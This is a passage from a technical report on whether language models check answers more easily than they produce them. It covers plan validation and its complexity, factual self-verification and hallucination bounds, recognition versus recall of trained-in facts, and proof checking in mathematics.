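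The researchers also tested whether they could get more accurate judgements from the models' internal activations than from their answers. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations with known labels. Across several sizes of Qwen3.5, the probes correctly distinguished valid candidate answers from invalid ones 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. On questions about the next state, the probes reached 88%. The comparison isn't quite fair because the probes were trained on correct labels, but some of these verification failures seem to occur after the relevant information is already in the network.

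Models have also become better at writing plans, so a separate check can improve their plans less. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) gave models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro one attempt at each task and graded the plans with VAL. As the title indicates, the best models now compete with specialized planning programs.

### Valid plans and shortest plans

The first six actions of the eight-action plan that Gemini accepted already reach the goal. The last two lift block b1 off b4 and put it back. Bohnet and colleagues count any plan that reaches the goal as correct, so Gemini was right to accept it, but checking preconditions and effects would never reveal that the last two actions are unnecessary.

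To confirm that six actions is the minimum, the checker has to rule out every shorter plan. Here a short argument is enough, because three blocks must move and each move takes two actions. No such shortcut is known for planning problems in general. In Blocksworld, a program can easily find a valid plan by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard when the number of blocks can grow. Checking that a given plan is the shortest can therefore be much harder than writing a valid one.

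In general, deciding whether a planning problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. As *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains, PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and the complete problems are the hardest in it. Deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost is also PSPACE-complete, a result that *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024) credits to Bylander (1994). Even a valid plan can be too long to check quickly. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so checking a plan for 30 disks means reading over a billion moves.

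A planner can supply a separate proof that its plan is the cheapest. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, describe certificates for the claim that no plan costs less than B. The certificate defines a property of pairs made up of a state and the cost of reaching it, and proves three things about the property:

- The starting state has it at cost 0.
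- Every action preserves it.
- No goal state has it at a cost below B.

Therefore, no sequence of actions reaches the goal for less than B. An independent program can check the proof without repeating the search the planner needed to produce it. Dold and colleagues say that certifying optimality is "still in its infancy", whereas programs such as VAL routinely check validity.

Some of Huang and colleagues' questions require reasoning about all possible plans, as checking optimality does, though the study did not test optimality itself. Some are about reachability, meaning what can ever become true from a given state, and others are about landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. With chain of thought, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% on one set of reachability questions, 53.8% on landmarks, and only 6.9% on a set about which actions can ever become possible.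 Larger models and longer reasoning helped much less on these questions than on plan validation.

Using a program for the search did not solve the problem, because the model still had to write the program. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote Python code to list the reachable states, its accuracy fell to 35.4% on reachability and 22.3% on landmarks. Its accuracy also fell on plan validation, which needs no such list, from 93.1% to 55.4%. Most failures on reachability and landmarks came from mistakes in translating the problem or listing the states. The code listed the states correctly for 325 of the benchmark's 1,040 questions, and the final answer was right for all 325.

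## Why does checking a remembered fact often add nothing?

A model can check a Sudoku grid or a plan against rules in the prompt, but it has no such rules for checking a trivia answer. If it answers "1871" when asked what year a church opened, nothing in the answer shows whether it is right. The model can only check the year against what it stored about the church during pretraining, which is also where the answer came from.

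If the model stored the right year, it probably wrote that year in its first answer. If it stored a wrong year, it will probably accept the same wrong year when checking. If it stored nothing about the church, it has to guess both times. A check can therefore correct only sampling errors, where the model gives the right answer the highest probability but sampling picks another. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, can avoid most of these errors without a check.

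This argument doesn't always hold. Other remembered facts can show that an answer is wrong, for example if the supposed author of a novel died before the events it describes. Recognizing an answer may also take less training than recalling it. Still, if the argument mostly holds, filtering a model's answers by its own verdicts should barely change its accuracy.

### The Natural Questions experiment

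Song and colleagues tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. As before, each base model judged 128 of its own answers per question, this time using only the probability it gave the word "Correct". The table shows the generation–verification gap in percentage points for two ways of filtering the answers.

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Gap, keeping the top fifth | Gap, cut-off of 0.8 |
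|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.51% | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| 1.5B | 13.87% | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| 7B | 29.09% | +0.79 | −0.05 |
| 72B | 41.45% | +0.28 | −0.05 |

All four models had plenty of room to improve, but no gap reached one point. On GSM8K word problems, keeping only the top fifth of answers, ranked by the same kind of verdict, raised these models' accuracy by 2.4 to 5.3 points. So the verdict format can't fully explain the small gaps.

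The main results cover only the Qwen-2 family. An appendix adds 17 more base models from the Qwen-1.5, Llama and Yi families, and none gained more than 0.79 points either. With the fixed cut-off, 17 of the 21 models lost accuracy, by up to 2.31 points. Using newer models, Lu and colleagues also found smaller verifier gains on most knowledge questions than on Sudoku or mathematics.

These base models date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may not behave the same way. Writing a justification might also have helped the models retrieve related facts, but the experiment used only one-word verdicts. Finally, the models judged only answers they had written themselves. Davidson and colleagues mainly study answers proposed by a user, who may suggest one that the model would never have produced.

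The gaps are a little smaller than the argument implies. Even a verifier that only shared the generator's preferences would shift the filtered answers toward the model's most frequent answer, which is usually right more often than a random sample. So either most of the 128 answers to each question were already the same, or the verdicts matched the model's preferences poorly.

### Errors in judging imply errors in answering

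*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a general link between producing answers and checking them. It divides a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements, V, and errors, E, and assumes that the training data contains only valid statements. The model is any probability distribution over the whole set, and its error rate is the probability that it writes an error.

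To turn the model into a classifier, they accept a statement if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. They test this classifier on an even mix. Half the test statements come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The result is

error rate ≥ 2 · misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model writes statements that the classifier accepts and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

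The test is half training statements and half errors, so the classifier's misclassification rate is the average of the share of training statements it rejects and the share of errors it accepts.

- The model writes each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors accepted is therefore no more than the probability that the model writes an accepted error.
- The share of training statements rejected is within δ of the probability that the model writes a rejected statement. Some of those rejected statements are errors. The rest are valid, and since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, together they account for at most |V|/|E|.

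Adding the two parts shows that twice the misclassification rate is at most the error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ, which rearranges to the formula.

For questions and answers, the correction |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. Suppose a model answers questions about people's birthdays, with 365 possible dates. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The training data always gives a date. The model has learned half of the people's birthdays, and for the rest it spreads its probability evenly over all the dates.

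When the model hasn't learned a person's birthday, it gives every date probability 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the correct one. Rejecting correct dates is its only mistake, and its misclassification rate is 25%. The model writes accepted answers exactly as often as they occur in the training distribution, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives the model an error rate of at least 50% − 0.5% = 49.5%, and the true rate is 49.9%.

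Suppose the model says "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it hasn't learned. It never makes an error, although the misclassification rate is still 25%. The model gives that answer half the time, but it never appears in the training data, so δ rises to 50%. The theorem still holds because this increase pushes the lower bound below zero.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling the probabilities of the accepted statements. Later training can make a model abstain more, so the result applies mainly to base models. The bound is also vacuous for true-or-false questions, where the correction |V|/|E| is 1, but Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

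The theorem leaves open the possibility that checking facts helps. Its classifier is the model's probability of writing an answer, whereas a model verifying its own answer responds to a new prompt and could in principle do better. The theorem also shows only that a model that classifies badly must make errors, so a model may classify well and still generate badly, as Razin and colleagues showed with Hamiltonian cycles.

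### Facts that appear once in training

No rule connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model can't work out one birthday from others. Kalai and colleagues model such facts by picking each correct answer at random, independently of the others. They measure the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N.

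Suppose ten training examples give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two strangers once each. Two of the ten examples are the only mention of a person, so the singleton rate is 20%. Alan Turing showed that this rate estimates the chance that the next example will be about somebody new. If the rate is high, many more people probably remain unmentioned.

For any learning algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

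error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 18%. The third term matters for smaller data sets. With 10,000 examples it is about 90%, and the formula gives no useful bound.

The errors can fall on facts the model has never seen rather than on those it has seen once. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm that comes close to this minimum, and an algorithm can do that by memorizing everything it has seen and guessing the rest. In practice, a language model may also fail to learn a fact from a single mention, which would add errors.

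A self-check can't recover a birthday that never appeared in the training data, because the verifier learned from the same data and can do no better than chance at telling the right date from a wrong one. It may still detect that the name is unfamiliar, which is information about the question but doesn't favor any particular answer.

### Models that can tell when they are likely to be right

Models can often estimate whether their answers are correct, which seems to conflict with the Natural Questions result. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters questions with the models' own answers, and asked whether each answer was true or false. They call the probability a model gives to "True" P(True). Across five tasks, including the trivia set TriviaQA, the largest model's answers with a P(True) above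 50% were correct far more often than its answers overall. This difference grew with model size, and they saw it as support for the intuition that checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, meaning it didn't match how often the answers were correct. With 20 examples, the scores were reasonably calibrated. The method also worked better on short answers when the model saw five of its own attempts at the question before being asked about one of them.

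But comparing accepted answers with all answers pools the questions, so it can't show whether the model spotted wrong answers or just hard questions. Another experiment by Kadavath and colleagues suggests that spotting hard questions could explain much of the result on trivia. They trained the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Given one TriviaQA question that the model usually answered correctly and one that it usually didn't, this predictor gave the first a higher score 86% of the time. Because its score depended only on the question, it could not have helped choose between two answers to the same question.

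*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures confidence by sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size. Further training after pretraining could destroy the calibration, and so could chain of thought. One likely cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, since it doesn't penalize guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that such training made calibration worse, while adding a reward for accurate confidence improved it.

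### Two questions and a gap of zero

In the following invented example, a model's verdicts are informative, but its gap is zero. For simplicity, P(True) for each answer equals the probability that the model writes that answer.

| Question | Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot (correct) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | Jane Austen | 0.10 | 0.10 |
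| What year did the church open? | 1871 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| | 1874 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | 1869 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | 1866 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model is right 90% of the time on the first question and 10% on the second, an average of 50%. If only the highest-rated answer to each question counts, accuracy rises to 100% on the first and falls to 0% on the second. The average is still 50%, so the gap, as Song and colleagues define it, is zero.

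The same verdicts look excellent in Kadavath and colleagues' comparison, which sets the accuracy of answers with a P(True) above 50% against the accuracy of all answers. Only "George Eliot" passes that threshold, so accuracy rises from 50% for all answers to 100% for accepted ones. The verdicts are therefore good enough for deciding when to abstain, but they don't help anyone find out when the church opened.

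The model's most probable year, "1871", is wrong here. Over many questions with these probabilities, a calibrated model's most probable answer would be right 40% of the time and its second most probable 30%. A score of 0.40 is therefore a good reason to withhold "1871", which is more likely to be wrong than right, but not to replace it, because every alternative is even less likely to be correct. Picking the most probable answer beats sampling from the model's probabilities, which would be right 30% of the time, but greedy decoding gets roughly the same benefit without a checking step.

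Whether a model should withhold an answer depends on the penalty for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If wrong answers lose no points, a calibrated model that gives its most probable answer to one question of each type averages 1.3 points, compared with 0.9 if it answers only the first. If a wrong answer loses a point, it averages 0.6 points by answering both and 0.8 by answering only the first. According to Kalai and colleagues, most widely used benchmarks follow the first rule, which rewards guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t.

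### Withholding and correcting in practice

A newer experiment lets us compare withholding an answer with correcting it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer about 7,200 TriviaQA questions, judge each answer, and then answer again. They used greedy decoding, so a second answer could not be better just because of random sampling.

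Of the model's first answers, 75.5% were correct. When it checked them, it accepted 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Withholding the rejected answers would have left about 91% of the answers, with about 82% of those correct, so even abstention would have helped only modestly. The model was better at rejecting wrong answers that the experimenters supplied, including plausible ones.

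Correction also helped somewhat, raising accuracy to 79.2% on the second attempt. This is an exception to the claim that checking a fact adds nothing. It doesn't contradict the church example, because only about 16% of the rejected answers were correct, so even a weak alternative was likely to be an improvement.

Still, the verdict predicted whether the model would change a wrong answer much better than it predicted whether the new answer would be correct. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. In both groups, only about a third of the changes produced a correct answer. Neither the model's stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. A probe trained on the model's internal activations did slightly better than chance.

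Training can make models better at choosing which answers to withhold. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes models trained on TriviaQA to check their own factual answers and withhold doubtful ones. They withheld wrong answers while keeping considerably more of the correct ones than two other abstention methods did.

Some evidence suggests that models do have useful information about which answer to a single question is right. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For every model and every type of question, P(True), the probability a model gives that an answer is correct when asked to judge it, ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than the model's probability of writing each answer did. However, the comparison favors checking more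 than a test using only the model's own answers would, because the researchers added the correct answer by hand when the model had not produced it, which happened on 64% of the questions.

Checking can improve the ranking of a model's answers without showing which one is best. One model was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine, and had a 76% chance of writing "BMW". P(True) for the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", was 0.98, much higher than the model's probability of writing it. But P(True) for "BMW Group" was also 0.98.

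Gekhman and colleagues also used questions with known answers to train a probe that scores answers from the models' internal activations. The table gives the average accuracy of different ways of choosing an answer. Except with greedy decoding, the answer was chosen from 1,000 samples.

| Way of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 22.0% |
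| Highest probability of being written | 22.3% |
| Highest score from the probe | 23.7% |
| Perfect choice | 44.3% |

The probe gains 10.4 points over random samples, but greedy decoding, which involves no checking, accounts for 7.9 of them. The remaining 2.5 points show that the activations hold some information the model did not use in its answers, though extracting it took labeled examples and access to the model's internals. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), a similar probe helped most on questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer across repeated attempts.

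## When can a model recognize a fact that it cannot recall?

A model that can't say what year a church opened may still recognize the right year when a user suggests it. The Natural Questions experiment could not detect this reliably, because the models judged only answers they had written. Davidson and colleagues tested it with answers the models had not written. They also invented the facts, so they could control how often each model had seen them.

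### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The facts covered six categories (politics, religion, science, medicine, society and societal bias), with 25 in each. A language model wrote ten differently worded training sentences for each fact, 1,500 in all. The models were a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

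After each pass through the sentences, the models answered questions that were not in the training data. A generation question asked for the missing half of a fact, such as the cure for the disease. A verification question proposed an answer and asked the model to judge it. Because models tend to agree with whatever a user proposes, Davidson and colleagues asked each verification question in two ways, once asking whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect. Corrupted questions proposed a false pairing, such as Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria.

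Verification improved before generation in all four model families, at both sizes, and in nearly every category. After too few passes, a model can neither produce nor recognize a fact. With more passes it can recognize the fact but not produce it, and with enough it can do both. The models rejected the false pairings about as often as before, so they had not simply become more likely to accept any pairing.

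Davidson and colleagues then trained the models further on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models largely lost the ability to produce the invented facts, while their ability to recognize them fell less and leveled off.

A weakness of the malaria question is that a model can reject Hoibalbali by knowing how doctors treat malaria, without knowing what Hoibalbali cures. Davidson and colleagues sensibly chose real diseases because nobody can say whether an invented drug cures another invented disease, but a model could pass the test merely by finding both invented names familiar. The researchers also added the facts after pretraining, and have not tested whether recognition comes first during pretraining.

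### Why recognition could come first

Davidson and colleagues mention a possible explanation from older research on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. A system that fills in a missing entity only has to score the right one above the other candidates, whereas a system that judges a single fact has to compare that fact's score with a fixed threshold.

Suppose a language model gives each possible answer a score, produces the answer with the highest score, and accepts any answer that scores above 3. If the correct answer scores 4 and a wrong one scores 5, the model produces the wrong answer but accepts the correct one when a user proposes it. Later training that raises the scores of wrong answers can therefore leave the model unable to recall a fact that it still recognizes.

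In this simple picture, checking its own answer doesn't help the model, because the wrong answer scores 5 and also passes the threshold. Whenever such a model recognizes the correct answer but produces another, it must also accept the one it produced, which has the higher score. Real models don't rely on a single score, as the better rankings from P(True) showed. But to the extent that the scores a model uses to produce and check answers agree, it can be useful for checking a user's suggestions even though it is poor at checking its own answers.

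### Accepting both the old and the new answer

In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues trained the models on changed versions of the facts. The models learned to produce the new answers but could still accept the old ones as correct, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. A user who asks such a model for the answer would think the update had worked, but the model would also confirm the old answer to a user who still believed it.

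The threshold picture allows for this because an update can raise the new answer to 6 and leave the old one at 4. Accepting both may also be reasonable for some facts. A disease can have two cures, and naming a new one doesn't imply that the old one fails. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes training texts with explicit statements that the new answer has replaced the old. Davidson and colleagues' verification questions would be a good test of whether such texts stop a model from accepting both.

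Research on editing facts in language models has mostly tested what the models produce. For example, *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports how often Qwen-3-4B still gave the old answer after a single update. On one set of facts, the rate was 9.8% with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, and 1.3% with the paper's own method. A model that produced only new answers would score 0% on this measure even if it still accepted every old answer as correct.

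A model can also return to an old answer while reasoning. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model trained to treat Swedish as the official language of Japan. In its reasoning, the model recalled the new fact, but then wrote that the language is really Japanese and answered "Japanese". The model had probably seen the old fact far more often than the new one, so this update is harder than replacing one invented fact with another.

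### Do current commercial models show the same pattern?

Davidson and colleagues also asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about S&P 500 closing prices, NBA scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They expected the media to cover the stock index most and old lottery draws least, so the three sets stand in for different amounts of exposure. They made the wrong proposals by changing prices by up to 2%, scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20.

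The table gives averages over the three sets at low reasoning effort. The last column, calculated for this report as a comparison, assumes that a model judges perfectly whenever it can produce the answer and otherwise guesses with a 50% chance of being right.

| Model | Answers produced correctly | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals rejected | Balanced verification accuracy | Expected from recall and guessing |
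|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

Davidson and colleagues subtract the first column of figures from the fourth and find a gap in every model. But every model's verification accuracy is within two points of what recall and guessing would produce, except GPT 5.4 Nano's, which is lower. These averages therefore give no clear evidence that the models recognize facts they can't recall. They don't rule it out, since poor judgement on some questions could offset recognition on others.

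The same problem affects the claim that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) widens the gap. GPT 5.4 Nano has the widest gap, at 39 points, although its verdicts were less accurate than chance. Refusals also widen the gap, because GPT 5.4 Mini and Nano often declined to state lottery numbers, which counts as a failure to produce them, but no model declined to judge a proposal.

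Some verdicts on the lottery relied on assumptions about the prompt rather than memory. In one response, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a set of numbers because statements in such prompts usually match the record. In another, it rejected the numbers because they might have been made up as a test.

The results for NBA games from 2013 look more like real recognition. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of the games, accepted 80% of correct proposals and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 84%, compared with the 75% expected from recall and guessing. With only 50 games, the difference could be due to chance. Davidson and colleagues imagine two friends who propose different scores for one of these games, one of them correct. If GPT 5.4's verdicts on the two scores are independent, it would accept only the correct score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2%, both 10% and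 neither 18%.

A model can also recognize a number that it remembers only approximately. Suppose it remembers each closing price to within 0.5% and accepts any proposed price within 0.5% of the one it remembers. It would rarely produce the exact price, but it would accept every correct proposal and reject about three quarters of the wrong ones.

A fourth set of questions asked which song held a given rank on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. Some wrong proposals were random songs from that week's top 10, and others were songs that had held the same rank a few weeks earlier or later. Both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected songs from nearby weeks less often than random ones, especially songs from one week away. In a statistical model that controlled for the year and the number of weeks, the odds of a correct rejection were roughly 40% lower for songs from nearby weeks.

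Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a trace of the "multi-verse" state. Ordinary confusion between similar facts seems at least as likely, because Gemini 3 Flash confused the right week with later weeks about as readily as with earlier ones, and a song from a later week can't be an outdated answer. The experiment does show that a plausible wrong answer is harder to reject than a random one, even when both are real hit songs.

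### Why was there no gap on Natural Questions?

According to Davidson and colleagues, the gap on Natural Questions was probably missing because the models had seen the facts often enough for recall to catch up with recognition. That is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy, which ranged from about 7% to 41% in the Qwen-2 family. For the explanation to hold, most of the facts must have been too rare for the models to recall or recognize, and very few can have been common enough to recognize but not to recall. This is possible if the range of frequencies that allows recognition without recall is narrow, but it remains a conjecture because neither study measured how often the facts appear in Qwen-2's training data.

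There is better evidence that the source of the proposed answers matters. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found that for 56% of questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from a model were wrong, so no verifier could have picked a correct one. On 9% of questions, their trained probe rated the correct answer above every wrong one even though it never appeared in the model's samples. When they added the correct answer wherever it was missing, the probe's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%. Some of a model's knowledge therefore helps only when someone else proposes the answer. The models' own verdicts might improve less than the probe's did.

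Models often rank the correct answer just below a wrong one, so missing candidates can't be the whole explanation. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that on one set of facts, Llama-3 8B ranked the correct answer first only 17.2% of the time but placed it among its top five 57.9% of the time. Sampling would often turn up such answers, but the verifier would have to reject a wrong answer that the model ranks higher.

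Models seem to have difficulty rejecting their own wrong answers, as Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with Gemma showed. On the 2013 games, filtering would raise GPT 5.4's accuracy from 50% to 87% if the model rejected its own wrong scores as reliably as the ones Davidson and colleagues altered at random. But the altered scores are probably much easier for it to reject than its own mistakes.

The two studies also differ in ways that nobody has tested separately. Song and colleagues used base models and took a one-word verdict, while Davidson and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions and let them reason first. Davidson and colleagues left selection among a model's own answers to later work. A direct test would take the models trained on invented facts and have them filter their own answers at each stage of training. If the threshold picture is right, filtering should help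 little even in the middle regime.

### Asking about the same fact in another way

A model may fail to recall a fact when asked one question but recall it easily when asked another. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced chain-of-verification, a method that uses this difference. The model drafts an answer, writes short questions that test the draft's claims, answers them, and then revises the draft. In the paper's example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answers "Chicago" and drops her from the list.

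Only about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. The two figures measure different things, because the model had to name people when given a city for the list question, but had to name a city when given a person for each separate question. Biographies usually give the fact in the second order, with the person first.

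Newer models still depend on this order. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Among stored facts, GPT-5 did better when the answer was the name that came second in the passage (82.9%) than when the answer came first (74%).

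Questions in the reverse order were no harder than the others when the models had four options to choose from, and they were easier for nine of the models. This is good evidence that current models can recognize facts they can't recall. However, a model can sometimes find the right option by eliminating the other three, which it can't do when a user proposes a single answer.

Chain-of-verification checks a model's draft with short questions that require recall rather than recognition. When Dhuliawala and colleagues used yes-or-no questions instead, the share of correct names on one set of lists fell from 22% to 19%. In some examples, ChatGPT agreed with a proposed fact whether or not it was true. Hiding the draft while the model answered the short questions also helped. On the lists of people by birthplace, 36% of names were correct with the draft hidden, 29% with it visible, and 17% with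 no checking.

Much of this improvement came from deleting errors. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, the best version of the method raised the share of supported facts from 56% to 71%, while the number of supported facts per biography fell slightly, from about 9.3 to 8.8. The method did recover missing facts on questions with several short answers, where the model found 46% of the correct answers instead of 38%.

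Reasoning before answering can also help a model recall a fact. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that reasoning models could not otherwise recall reliably, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, give two reasons for such gains. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, whatever their content, and writing down related facts can help it recall the right one. If the model invents those related facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

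Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning barely changed recall. But they compared low and medium reasoning effort, while Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the first few steps of reasoning.

All these methods depend on the model's own memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives this as a reason to combine chain-of-verification with a search of outside documents.

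## How much easier is it to check mathematics than to do it?

The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question by fixed rules, so a model doesn't have to remember the answer to check it. How much less work checking takes than solving depends on the kind of check the problem allows.

### Substituting, recomputing and reading a proof

Suppose the task is to find a root of x³ − 4x² + x + 6 = 0, and the proposed answer is 3. Substituting 3 gives 27 − 36 + 3 + 6 = 0, so the answer is right. The solver may have had to factor the cubic or try several numbers, but the checker needs only a few multiplications and additions. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the root, so a mistake in the solver's method can't affect it. But it tests only whether the number is a root. If the question asks for the largest root, 2 is wrong but still passes the check (8 − 16 + 2 + 6 = 0).

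Checking the answer to a word problem can take as much work as solving it. Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 9 pencils to each of 15 pupils. The number left is 168 − 135 = 33. To check this, the checker has to do both multiplications again, even when working backwards from 33. This can expose a slip, but if the two results differ, the checker still has to find out which one is right. A model that misread the question may also misread it the same way again.

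A reader can check a proof at every line. For example, a solution of x³ = 4x might divide both sides by x, get x² = 4, and conclude that x is 2 or −2. The arithmetic is correct, but the division is valid only if x isn't zero, and 0 is also a solution. To find the error, the reader has to notice a case that the solution never mentions. A finished Sudoku grid that breaks the rules always breaks them in at least two rows, columns or boxes, but a single invalid step is enough to make a proof fail.

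### Finding a path and testing its links

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical argument that checking a proof is easier than writing one in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. They treat a deduction as a path through a directed graph, where each point is a stage of the reasoning and each arrow is a valid inference. The solver has to find a path from the premises to the conclusion, while the verifier only has to confirm that each arrow in a proposed path exists. If five inferences are possible at every point and the proof takes ten steps, there are almost ten million possible paths, but the verifier has to check only ten arrows.

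The verifier can test all the arrows at once because no test depends on another. Feng and colleagues prove that this puts the check in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a single pass through it can do any computation in this class. Finding a path is harder if standard but unproved assumptions hold. When each inference needs only one premise, the task is graph reachability, which is complete for the class NL. When inferences combine several premises, as they usually do in mathematics, the task is P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in P.

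The paper overstates how hard reachability is by placing it beyond circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. A standard method solves it at that depth by finding all connections of up to two arrows, joining them into connections of up to four, then eight, and so on. But reachability still isn't known to be in TC⁰, so the basic contrast between finding and checking a path remains.

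The contrast also concerns a single pass through the network. A model that writes out a chain of thought makes one pass per token, so the depth limit doesn't apply to it in the same way.

A more serious weakness is that the proof treats checking each link as a table lookup. No table lists all the valid inferences in mathematics. Deciding whether one line follows from the line before can be hard, particularly if "clearly" replaces a page of argument. In the extreme case, a "proof" that only states that the theorem follows from the axioms has one link, and checking that link means proving the theorem.

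The argument fails completely for a final answer without its derivation. The number 33 comes with no steps to check, so a verifier has to solve the problem itself, which is the generator's task. The root of the cubic is an exception because the verifier can substitute it into the equation, a short check that doesn't depend on how the solver found the root.

The experiments in the paper don't test the path argument. To measure the gap, Feng and colleagues had a verifier score each answer by the total log-probability of its tokens, which measures how likely the verifier would have been to write that answer. This scoring doesn't explicitly check the steps. The verifier that helped a generator most was usually a different model.

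### Verdicts on olympiad proofs

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) traces verifiers that learn from whether a solution's final answer is correct back to 2021 work by Cobbe and colleagues on mathematical word problems. Full proofs are harder to check because they have no final number to compare with the right one.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours judging the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard 58% of the steps were correct, but the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step.

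The three models then judged the steps in their own solutions. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps a model had written correctly with the share it judged correctly. The second share was higher on all but a few problems, so they conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it.

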